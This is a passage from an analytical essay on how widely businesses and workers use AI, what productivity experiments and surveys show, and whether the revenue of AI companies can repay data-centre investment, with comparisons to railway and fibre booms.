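Other surveys give very different shares. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55 percent of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks on the job. But 30 percent of those users hadn't used it in the past week, which leaves about 38 percent of all workers, almost the same as the 39.2 percent. The Washington Times (2026) reported a lower figure, one worker in four, from an October 2025 Federal Reserve household survey. That survey is older and covers only generative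 AI, but these differences may not explain the whole gap.

### How many companies use it?

The Census Bureau has asked American businesses about AI since September 2023 and now publishes a new figure every two weeks. The earlier figures below come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), and the later ones from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's running table of the Census data.

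| Period | What the business had to have used in the past two weeks | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Winter 2023–24 | The same | About 5% |
| Late 2025 | The same | About 10% |
| To 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| To 4 October 2026 | The same | 24.6% |
| To 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence", formerly called AI, in any business function | 25.0% |

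Much of the rise from 5 to 25 percent comes from a change in the question. The original wording was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A bakery that used ChatGPT only to write job advertisements could truthfully have answered no in October 2025 and yes in December. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) calculates that the new wording raised the figure for manufacturing by 159 percent, or 7.5 percentage points. The rise from 17.3 to 24.6 percent with the wording unchanged is better evidence that adoption grew.

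The old question also led to a false alarm in September 2025, when the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data that seemed to show AI use at large companies falling from about 14 percent to 12. Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the new wording, use at companies with 250 or more employees had risen from about 30 percent in February 2026 to about 41 percent in October. The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order renamed the technology "Super Intelligence", but this seems to have made little difference so far.

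Estimates of AI adoption depend as much on how a survey counts companies as on what it asks. Allen compares surveys from late 2025 in which 18 percent of firms used AI, while 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that did. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of the workers. If 18 of 99 firms with ten employees each use AI, and so does one firm with 1,000 employees, then 19 percent of the firms use AI, and those firms employ 59 percent of the workers.

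*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent of businesses in data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, paid for an AI product in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of "all businesses", but the data cover only Ramp's customers, who may be unusually keen on new software. The data also omit free tools and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

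Most adopters don't use AI very widely. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyses the Census Bureau's special survey on AI from the winter of 2025–26, found that 57 percent of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week.

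### What Gartner's surveys measured

Several of the gloomiest figures about AI in business come from Gartner. They measure different things, and most of them set a high bar.

Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people between January and April at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million. Only 22 percent had "successfully scaled AI across multiple business units" or adopted an AI-first approach. The other 78 percent could include a company with one excellent tool in one department. Gartner also found that 17 percent of organisations had deployed AI agents, which is a measure of use rather than value, and that more than 60 percent expected to deploy them within two years.

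Journalists reported another Gartner figure, 3 percent, in at least two ways. Kelly (2026), in *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’*, gives it as the share of organisations that had achieved their "desired cost savings" through productivity gains. Moore (2026), in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*, similarly refers to productivity and savings goals. The headline of Kelly's article and TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) instead present it as the share that had recorded any savings. A company that wanted to save $10 million but saved $6 million would be among the 97 percent that missed their goals. The figure therefore shows that companies expected too much, but not that 97 percent of them saved nothing.

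More companies report some benefit from AI than report a large one. *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 13 percent of chief information officers in a Gartner survey had seen "significant or transformational value". In a 2026 survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries by the consultancy McKinsey, described by Benaich, 37 percent credited AI with some positive effect on operating earnings. McKinsey sells advice on AI, and its respondents had to estimate what earnings would have been without AI, which is hard to know.

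Gartner also says that about one AI use case in five succeeds, the same rate as before, even though companies are trying many more. Benefits can still grow at a constant success rate. A company that tries 30 use cases instead of ten would have six successes instead of two, though it would also pay for 24 failures.

The same applies to Gartner's forecast that companies will cancel more than 40 percent of AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor control of risks. When Gartner first made this forecast, in June 2025, it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents actually sold them, which would make many cancellations sensible. The forecast could come true even if agents were profitable overall. For example, a company that starts ten projects at $100,000 each, cancels four and earns $250,000 from each of the other six makes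 a profit of $500,000.

Employees are more positive than managers. Gartner (2025) reported in October that 88 percent of human-resources leaders said their organisations had not gained significant business value from AI tools. Yet 62 percent of the 2,986 employees in a separate Gartner survey said AI had saved them time, and 7 percent said they had lost time by using it. Managers may not see everything employees do with AI. According to Gartner (2026), 88 percent of employees who have a company AI tool also use personal ones for work.

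### Did 95 percent of AI pilots fail?

The best-known figure about failed AI projects comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a summer 2025 report by MIT NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The report said that 95 percent of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI, and many news articles said that 95 percent of pilots had failed.

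The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at conferences. They counted a tool as a success if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. They relied on what people told them rather than on company accounts, and described their figures only as directionally accurate. A tool that saved everyone a little time might not have counted as a success, so the claim of "zero return" goes well beyond what they measured.

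The 95 percent isn't even the failure rate of pilots. For AI tools built for a specific task, the report gives these figures:

1. Sixty percent of organisations had looked into one.
2. Twenty percent had reached a pilot.
3. Five percent had put one into successful use.

Of the organisations that had run a pilot, a quarter had succeeded so far. Eighty percent of all organisations had never run one. General chatbots such as ChatGPT did much better, with about 40 percent of organisations reporting that they had deployed one.

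The sample was also small. If the 5 percent came from the interviews, it represents about three of 52 organisations. Even if those 52 had been chosen at random, the true share could be between 2 and 16 percent, and people who agree to an interview or attend a conference are not a random sample. The research ended in June 2025, when many of the pilots were only months old and AI agents were far weaker than they are now.

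MIT NANDA also stood to benefit from the report's conclusion. The report attributed the failures to tools that don't learn or remember, and recommended the kind of networked agents that the project was developing. Even so, its finding that few specialised tools had got past the trial stage by mid-2025 is plausible, and Gartner's surveys are consistent with it.

### Experiments with programmers

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can compare the same kind of work with and without AI. In the best-known early experiment, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to build a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 minutes for those without it. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft or its subsidiary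 GitHub, which sells Copilot, and the task was short, self-contained and new to everyone.

Gains were smaller on real projects. Cui and colleagues studied nearly 5,000 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and found that giving Copilot to a randomly chosen group raised the number of tasks they completed by about 26 percent. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026), a review of such studies, stresses how much the gains depended on the setting.

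*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a later study from METR, found the opposite. It recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on large, mature projects they had worked on for five years on average, according to a passage from the study quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The study randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. Developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

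The developers lost time checking and correcting the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. Sixteen people are too few to represent all programmers, but the gap between what they believed and what happened is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time they save.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools from August 2025, and this time AI seemed to help.

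| Study | AI used | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | An early version of GitHub Copilot | With and without AI on one set task | 55.8% less time |
| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | With and without AI on developers' own projects | 19% more time |
| METR (2026), returning developers | Tools from late 2025 | The same | 18% less time (between 38% less and 9% more) |
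| METR, new developers | Tools from late 2025 | The same | 4% less time (between 15% less and 9% more) |
| METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | One model against the other | Fable 5 users matched eight hours' work in about 4.4 hours |

Both results from late 2025 are consistent with AI having made no difference. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) think the experiment probably underestimated the benefit, as they explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made their time hard to measure.

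A study can underestimate the average benefit of AI if the developers who would benefit most refuse to take part. Suppose AI would save five developers 40 percent of their time and another five 5 percent, for a true average of 22.5 percent. If four of the first five refuse, the average among the remaining six is only about 11 percent.

The slowdown measured in 2025 no longer reflects how AI tools affect programmers. METR concluded that the tools of late 2025 probably sped developers up, and models have improved a great deal since. In a November 2026 pilot study, METR randomly assigned participants to use either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a program that trains AI models run faster. Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The study covers a single task that suits AI well, but it suggests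 that a few months of progress in the models made a large difference to the people using them.

Programmers' own estimates are higher still. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first experiment had been.

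### Customer service and office work

The evidence from other jobs is thinner. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies during online chats. With it, agents resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour. Newer agents gained the most, apparently because the suggestions spread the best agents' practices. The assistant used an early model from the GPT-3 family, so today's models might help more, or handle the chat without an agent.

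Dillon and colleagues ran one of the largest field experiments on ordinary office work, with 7,137 people at 66 companies. They gave a random half access to an AI tool inside their email, meeting and writing programs. After several months, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email, but the researchers found no change in the amount or mix of their other work. Unlike reading email faster, changing how a team divides its work requires other people's agreement.

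Recent surveys show similarly mixed results. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 American employees in July. Workers reported saving time on 37 percent of tasks where AI did part of the work and 53 percent of tasks where it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Some of that extra time may have been worthwhile, for example if people used AI to do a more thorough job. Workers used two-thirds of the AI's output with minor edits or none.

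### Wages and jobs

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), the most careful early study of wages, found that chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours. It surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed useful, including teaching, journalism and software development. It linked their answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. The data ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but very little of that led to higher pay.

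The surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were in use, so the study can't show how AI affects wages now. It is better evidence of how long any effect takes to appear, because unusually good records showed none after two years of widespread use.

Young workers may be an exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other occupations. Older workers in the same occupations were unaffected. Interest rates rose and technology companies cut back after overhiring in the same years. The researchers tried to account for such causes, but may not have removed their effects completely.

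Most American companies still report that AI has had no effect on jobs. Tabarrok cites a Census question about how AI had affected firms' total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 percent of firms said it had increased, 2.0 percent said it had decreased and 95.7 percent saw no change. But only about 18 percent of firms were using AI. If all the firms reporting a change were AI users, nearly a quarter of users had seen one (4.3 / 18 ≈ 24 percent). The figures are also for firms rather than jobs, and if AI led a manager not to create a job, the manager might well answer "no change".

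Firms that have gone furthest with AI report more job cuts. In a survey of 350 respondents, Gartner's *Autonomous Business and AI Layoffs May Create Budget Room* (2026) found that about 80 percent of organisations testing or using autonomous technology had reduced their workforce. Organisations with high returns and those with poor returns had cut staff at nearly the same rate, so the cuts are not evidence that the technology was working. HR Grapevine (2026) reports Gartner's estimate that less than 1 percent of layoffs in the first half of 2025 came from AI making employees more productive, and adds that many companies were cutting staff because they expected gains that might never come. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2029 companies will have rehired 30 percent of the employees they replaced with AI.

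### Where the saved time goes

The worker survey published by FRED Blog helps explain why large gains in experiments can look small across a whole economy. In the second quarter of 2026, workers used AI in about 6.3 percent of their working hours, and it saved them time equal to 2.2 percent of all hours. Without AI, the work done in those 6.3 hours out of every 100 would have taken 8.5 hours. Workers therefore saved about a quarter of the time on tasks where they used AI (2.2 / 8.5 ≈ 26 percent), which is close to the results of the better field experiments. The saving across all their work was much smaller because they used AI for only a small part of it.

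Checking reduces the gain further. If a task takes T minutes by hand, giving the AI instructions takes p minutes and checking its answer takes v, and the worker has to start again by hand whenever the answer is no good, the average time with AI is

p + v + (1 − q) × T

where q is the chance of a usable answer. AI saves time only if q is greater than (p + v) / T. For an hour-long task with five minutes of instructions and ten of checking, the AI needs to succeed only 25 percent of the time. If checking takes 40 minutes, it needs to succeed 75 percent of the time. Better models raise q, so they can turn a loss into a gain quite suddenly, but they don't necessarily make the answer any quicker to check. The formula also assumes that the worker catches every mistake.

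Writing code is only part of a programmer's job. If programmers spend 30 percent of their time on it and AI halves that, a project needs only 15 percent less of their time, since they still have to meet customers, agree on a design and test the result. *MIT追踪10万名开发者，揭示了AI编程的转化真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, reports a much larger gap in an MIT study of 100,000 developers, where the amount of code had grown 17-fold but the amount of software by only about 30 percent.

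Companies can try to remove these bottlenecks by reorganising. Gartner (2025) surveyed 1,973 managers and found that business units that had redesigned their work were twice as likely to exceed their revenue goals as those that had only handed out AI tools. Well-run units may be better at both redesigning work and meeting revenue goals, so the redesign may not have caused the difference.

Poor records make any benefit harder to see. In Gartner's survey of 1,303 people, about 11 percent of organisations didn't know what their departments had spent on AI in 2025. Companies that constantly tracked their returns reported a positive return on 81 percent of their AI projects. But they also dropped projects that were doing badly, so the remaining ones were bound to look better.

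### The case that the value is small

A sceptic can accept all of this and still conclude that generative AI isn't worth very much to most companies. The time savings are workers' own estimates, and METR's first experiment showed that people can think AI is saving them time when it is slowing them down. Even if the estimates are right, the saving rose only from 1.6 to 2.2 percent of working hours in almost two years, while the models improved enormously. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen no gain, though they had every reason to notice a large one. Companies may need time to reorganise before they benefit, but believers could repeat that explanation indefinitely, much as promoters of blockchain used to point to the trough of disillusionment.

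This is a reasonable reading of the evidence up to 2025. It is weaker for 2026, because the Danish study and the executives' answers mostly or entirely describe older models. Some people can also benefit a lot even if the average benefit is small. If the weekly users account for all of the saving and work a 40-hour week, they each save a little over two hours a week. For someone who earns $40 an hour, saving half an hour a month is enough to cover a $20 monthly subscription. The employer gains only if the employee does something useful with the time. Employees also gain if they finish early or work fewer evenings, but that benefit won't appear in any company's accounts.

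The executives also expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5 percent. Both forecasts can be checked around the start of 2029 to settle part of the argument. A productivity gain of 1.4 percent would be modest compared with what has been promised for AI, but it is more than twice what Acemoglu expected for the whole economy over ten years.

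## Can AI revenue repay the investment?

AI companies' revenue is growing very fast but is still small compared with the cost of the data centres and chips behind it. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion in capital investments that quarter, mainly in AI data centres and chips. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because a data centre earns money for years and the four companies have many other sources of income. Whether AI revenue can repay the investment depends mostly on how long the chips stay useful and how long revenue keeps growing.

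### Spending by the cloud companies

The four companies spent 84 percent more in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They have also raised their full-year spending plans since January.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $79 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
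| Google | $51 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $45 billion | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| All four | Over $210 billion | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

AI accounts for most of the increase in spending, though about a third of Amazon's spending in the quarter went to businesses other than its cloud. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

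Until recently, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft could easily afford their AI spending. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the past twelve months from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Microsoft did better. *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) describes a widening gap between the company and rivals that increasingly have to raise money from investors. Amazon told analysts, "We can fund this plan." It probably can, but the AI boom now depends more on lenders and shareholders than it did a year ago.

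### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's figures come from the filing for its stock-market listing, first published in October 2026 and updated in November. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from journalists who saw its documents or spoke to people who had.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | Almost 50% | About 47% |
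| Revenue compared with a year earlier | Almost 3 times | About 12 times |
| Operating loss, counting pay in shares | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |

The gap in revenue is partly due to accounting. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some similar sales (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

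Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). Most of the loss came from convertible notes it had issued, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, rather than from spending. When Anthropic's value rises, so does the value of the shares it may have to hand over, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss. Such changes made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion first-half loss, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026).

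Anthropic's cash position was much healthier. In the first half it took in about $3.45 billion more than it spent, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). In the second quarter it earned about $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025.

The bigger risk is what Anthropic has promised to buy. Tully counted $630 billion in contracts for computing capacity in the October filing, 70 percent of which Anthropic can't cancel. The final prospectus put all committed infrastructure spending at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic can manage these commitments if revenue keeps growing as it has, but if growth stops, it will have to pay for computers it doesn't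 need. Growth has already slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

OpenAI is much further from breaking even. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). It also expects revenue to triple from $35 billion this year to about $105 billion in 2027. But its annualised revenue (roughly, the latest month's sales multiplied by 12) was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If it is the same at the end of December, monthly revenue would have to grow by about 11 percent every month of 2027 for the year's total to reach $105 billion.

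### Gartner's calculation

In October 2026, Gartner (2026) published an estimate of how far AI revenue will fall short by 2030. The details below come from its announcement and from Hong's *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (2026).

1. AI capital spending comes to about $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030, of which about $6 trillion is due after 2026.
2. The owners of the data centres also have financing costs, such as interest on loans.
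3. They need a 12 percent return on invested capital, meaning yearly profit as a share of the money put in. Gartner treats 12 percent as the hurdle rate, the lowest return that makes the investment worthwhile.
4. To cover all of this, they would need $8.5 trillion in cumulative revenue, the total for all the years through 2030.
5. Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion of AI revenue to reach them, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion.

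Data centre owners receive only part of what customers pay for AI. For example, someone might pay $20 a month for a writing app whose maker spends $6 of that on computing. Hong reports that Gartner expects AI revenue to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030, with at most 30 percent counting towards the data centres. Thirty percent of $4.4 trillion is only $1.3 trillion, so these numbers are consistent only if $4.4 trillion is the revenue for 2030 alone. Total revenue over the whole period would then be about $12 trillion.

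Gartner also says that over $3.5 trillion of spending could be exposed to impairment. A company records a new machine in its books at cost and lowers the value each year as the machine ages. If the company later expects the machine to earn less than its recorded value, it has to write the value down and report the difference as a loss, called an impairment. Suppose a server costs $100,000 and should last five years. After two years it is in the books at $60,000. If the owner now expects it to bring in only $35,000, the impairment is $25,000. The write-down uses no cash, because the company paid for the server two years earlier.

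Saying that $3.5 trillion "could be exposed" is weaker than forecasting that it will vanish. Gartner's warning depends on AI providers continuing to spend at their current pace, and they can still cancel much of what they plan for 2027 to 2030. Ending the comparison in 2030 also makes the gap look larger, because a data centre that opens that year will earn most of its revenue later. Gartner says the 12 percent return might arrive at the end of 2032, at the earliest. However, its published list of costs leaves out electricity and staff, which revenue also has to pay for. *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026) notes that the consultancy Bain had recently found a similar gap.

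Amazon, Microsoft and Google could cover AI losses from their other businesses for years, but neoclouds, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, could not. Gartner predicts that more than 80 percent of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030 (Gibson, 2026, *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*).

### How the answer changes

A much simpler version of the calculation shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose a company spends $100 million on AI chips, and in the first year they bring in R = $25 million after electricity and other running costs. That income then changes by a fraction g each year until the chips wear out or become obsolete after L years. The investment earns at least 12 percent if

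R/1.12 + R(1 + g)/1.12² + … + R(1 + g)^(L − 1)/1.12^L ≥ $100 million

Dividing by 1.12 for each year of waiting reflects the 12% a year the company could have earned elsewhere. The table gives the left-hand side in millions of dollars.

| Chip lifetime | Income falls 20% a year | Income stays flat | Income grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 50 | 60 | 72 |
| 4 years | 58 | 76 | 99 |
| 5 years | 64 | 90 | 129 |
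| 6 years | 68 | 103 | 160 |

With flat income, the chips just earn the required return if they last six years. If they last three, they bring in $75 million in total, which is less than the company invested. If income falls by 20 percent a year, they earn far less than the required return even over six years.

Google told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. In 2025, Amazon cut its figure for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that two or three years was more accurate. Cloud companies reply that older chips still do useful work, such as running smaller models, after the newest ones take over the hardest jobs. Both sides may be right, since a six-year-old chip can work well and still earn very little. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity,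 which lowers the price an owner can charge for an old one, although a shortage can hold the price up for a while.

Growth matters just as much for the industry as a whole. Suppose the data centres' share of AI revenue was $200 billion in 2025 (an invented figure). It would have to grow by about 44 percent a year for the total through 2030 to reach Gartner's $3.6 trillion, and by about 81 percent a year to reach $8.5 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown faster than that over the past year, but sustaining such growth until 2030 would be much harder. At 44 percent, the total would reach almost $8 trillion by the end of 2032, though the data centres' owners would have bought more chips by then.

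### Suppliers that fund their customers

Some of the money AI companies spend comes from their suppliers. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026 included $15 billion from large cloud providers, among them Amazon, from which Anthropic had recently agreed to buy a large amount of capacity, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Askayo, 2026). Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, a large shareholder in the company, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors).

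Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. If those chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and $7 billion in profit, but it has $3 billion less cash than before and a stake in its customer. The stake may be worth far more than $10 billion if the AI company finds enough paying users, but otherwise the chipmaker loses both the value of the stake and a large customer.

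Analysts worry about suppliers financing their customers partly because it has gone wrong before. During the dot-com boom, the equipment maker Lucent agreed to lend the telephone company Winstar up to $2 billion, much of it to buy Lucent's equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, owing Lucent about $700 million. Some of Lucent's sales had happened only because Lucent financed them, so its sales figures overstated demand.

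Nvidia rejected the comparison in a memo to analysts in November 2025. It said it didn't rely on such arrangements to increase its revenue, and that the companies it invested in raised most of their money from others. The objection has some merit. Lucent made loans, which a struggling customer has to repay, whereas Nvidia mostly buys shares. Anthropic's computing bill for the second quarter was $5.6 billion, and its sales to customers were twice that. The cloud providers' $15 billion would have covered about eight months of computing at that rate. The worry is more serious for OpenAI, whose losses exceed its revenue and which can keep buying at this rate only while others will fund it.

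### Railways and fibre

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s produced both a national transport system and heavy losses. In 1846 Parliament passed more than 250 acts authorising new lines, and companies never built about a third of the railways it approved. Investors could buy a share for a small deposit, but the company could demand the rest when it needed to pay for construction. Many had promised more than they could afford and had to sell. Railway shares fell by about two-thirds between 1845 and 1850. Over roughly the same period, the network grew from about 2,000 miles to more than 6,000, and trains still use many of the lines.

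The telecoms boom of the late 1990s followed a similar course. Companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable, encouraged by a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year, which was extremely fast but not fast enough to fill the cables. By some estimates, less than 5 percent of the fibre was in use in 2001. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the biggest builders, went bankrupt in 2002. The forecasters were right that people would want far more internet, and video services later used the capacity.

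Investors can therefore lose money on a technology that succeeds, because their return depends on what they paid. Suppose a company is valued at $1.4 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth in early December, and in ten years makes $90 billion in yearly profit. That would put it among the most profitable companies in the world. If investors then valued it at 20 times that profit, or $1.8 trillion, people who bought at $1.4 trillion would have earned about 2.5 percent a year, ignoring dividends and new shares. For them to earn 10 percent a year at the same multiple, the company would have to make about $180 billion in yearly profit.

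Competition can have the same effect. Railway companies built rival lines between the same towns, and fibre companies laid cables along the same routes, so prices fell and customers got much of the benefit. OpenAI's revenue recovered this autumn partly because it cut prices aggressively, according to Dina's November article.

Most railway and telecoms builders depended on the boom, while much of the money for AI has come from companies with large profits from advertising, software and online shopping. A fall in AI revenue wouldn't bankrupt Google. But OpenAI and the neoclouds have less of this protection, and the cloud companies' protection is shrinking as their free cash flow disappears.

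### Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions for a bubble

Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, business-school professors at the University of Maryland, compared dozens of technologies in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) to find out why only some led to a bubble in share prices. They concluded that four conditions make a bubble more likely: uncertainty about how the technology will make money, companies that depend almost entirely on it, inexperienced investors, and a persuasive story that gets people to believe the same thing at once.

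People disagree less than they used to about whether AI works, but nobody knows which companies will profit from it. Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time this year. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) states that the $50 billion in annualised revenue OpenAI reported in October was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. If a company's own figures can change that much in a month, outsiders have little chance of valuing it accurately. Radio was in a similar position in the early 1920s, when it was plainly useful but broadcasters had not yet settled on advertising to pay for it.

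Goldfarb and Kirsch call a company that depends on a single technology a pure play. Investors excited about AI can bid up the price of a pure play without also buying an advertising business or a chain of warehouses. Until recently, the public could buy few AI pure plays other than some neoclouds. That changed on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each in the largest stock-market listing ever. The shares opened at $111.50.

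Anyone with a phone can buy AI shares, as people did with cryptocurrencies, but there is less evidence on how much beginners have affected the price. Professional investors and large companies supplied most of the early money for OpenAI and Anthropic. Now that Anthropic is listed, ordinary savers can take over more of the risk, some of them without choosing to, through funds that buy the whole market.

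AI also has a powerful story, that machines will soon do most of the work people do. It is easy to understand, and the promised market is almost unlimited. Amazon told analysts that this is "a once in a lifetime opportunity". ChatGPT had an effect in 2022 similar to that of Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic, which Goldfarb and Kirsch say persuaded Americans that aviation had arrived and set off a boom in aviation shares.

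So three of the conditions clearly hold, and the one about inexperienced investors probably does. Goldfarb went further in October 2025, telling Wired that AI scored eight out of eight on the scale he and Kirsch had devised. But the conditions make a bubble likely, not certain, and they don't show when one will burst. Investors are also less carried away than in early 2000. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) mentions growing nervousness about the sums going into AI. OpenAI has had to give investors more time to join a $20 billion funding round, and Anthropic's value has slipped from $1.5 trillion at its listing to $1.4 trillion. This could be healthy caution or the start of a crash.

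### What a crash would leave behind

AI chips age quickly, whereas a railway cutting can last more than a century and buried fibre can last decades. In the third quarter, about 65 percent of Google's technical spending went on servers and networking equipment, and 35 percent on data centres, which Google expects to last between seven and 40 years. Tully puts the share of chips and other equipment higher, at about 80 percent of a data centre's cost.

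If an AI company spends $100 billion on equipment that lasts six years and buildings that last 20, the equipment has no book value after six years. The buildings are still worth about $24.5 billion in the books with Google's split between equipment and buildings, or $14 billion with Tully's. They would also have grid connections, which can take years to get and which other industries could use. The company would still have its trained models, which are files that cost almost nothing to copy, but running them takes chips, and better models may soon replace them.

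A crash could still help universities and small companies by letting them rent computing power that they can't afford now, much as internet start-ups found cheap capacity on fibre networks after 2002. They would have to act quickly, though, because three-year-old chips bought at a bankruptcy sale might be useful for another three years, while the buyers of unused fibre could wait a decade for demand to catch up.

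## What do the earlier cases tell us about AI?

Blockchains and Kubernetes are a useful guide to why companies are slow to benefit from a new technology, and why its makers may not profit from it. They are a much worse guide to how capable AI will become, because neither improved nearly as fast.

| Measure | Blockchains | Kubernetes | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
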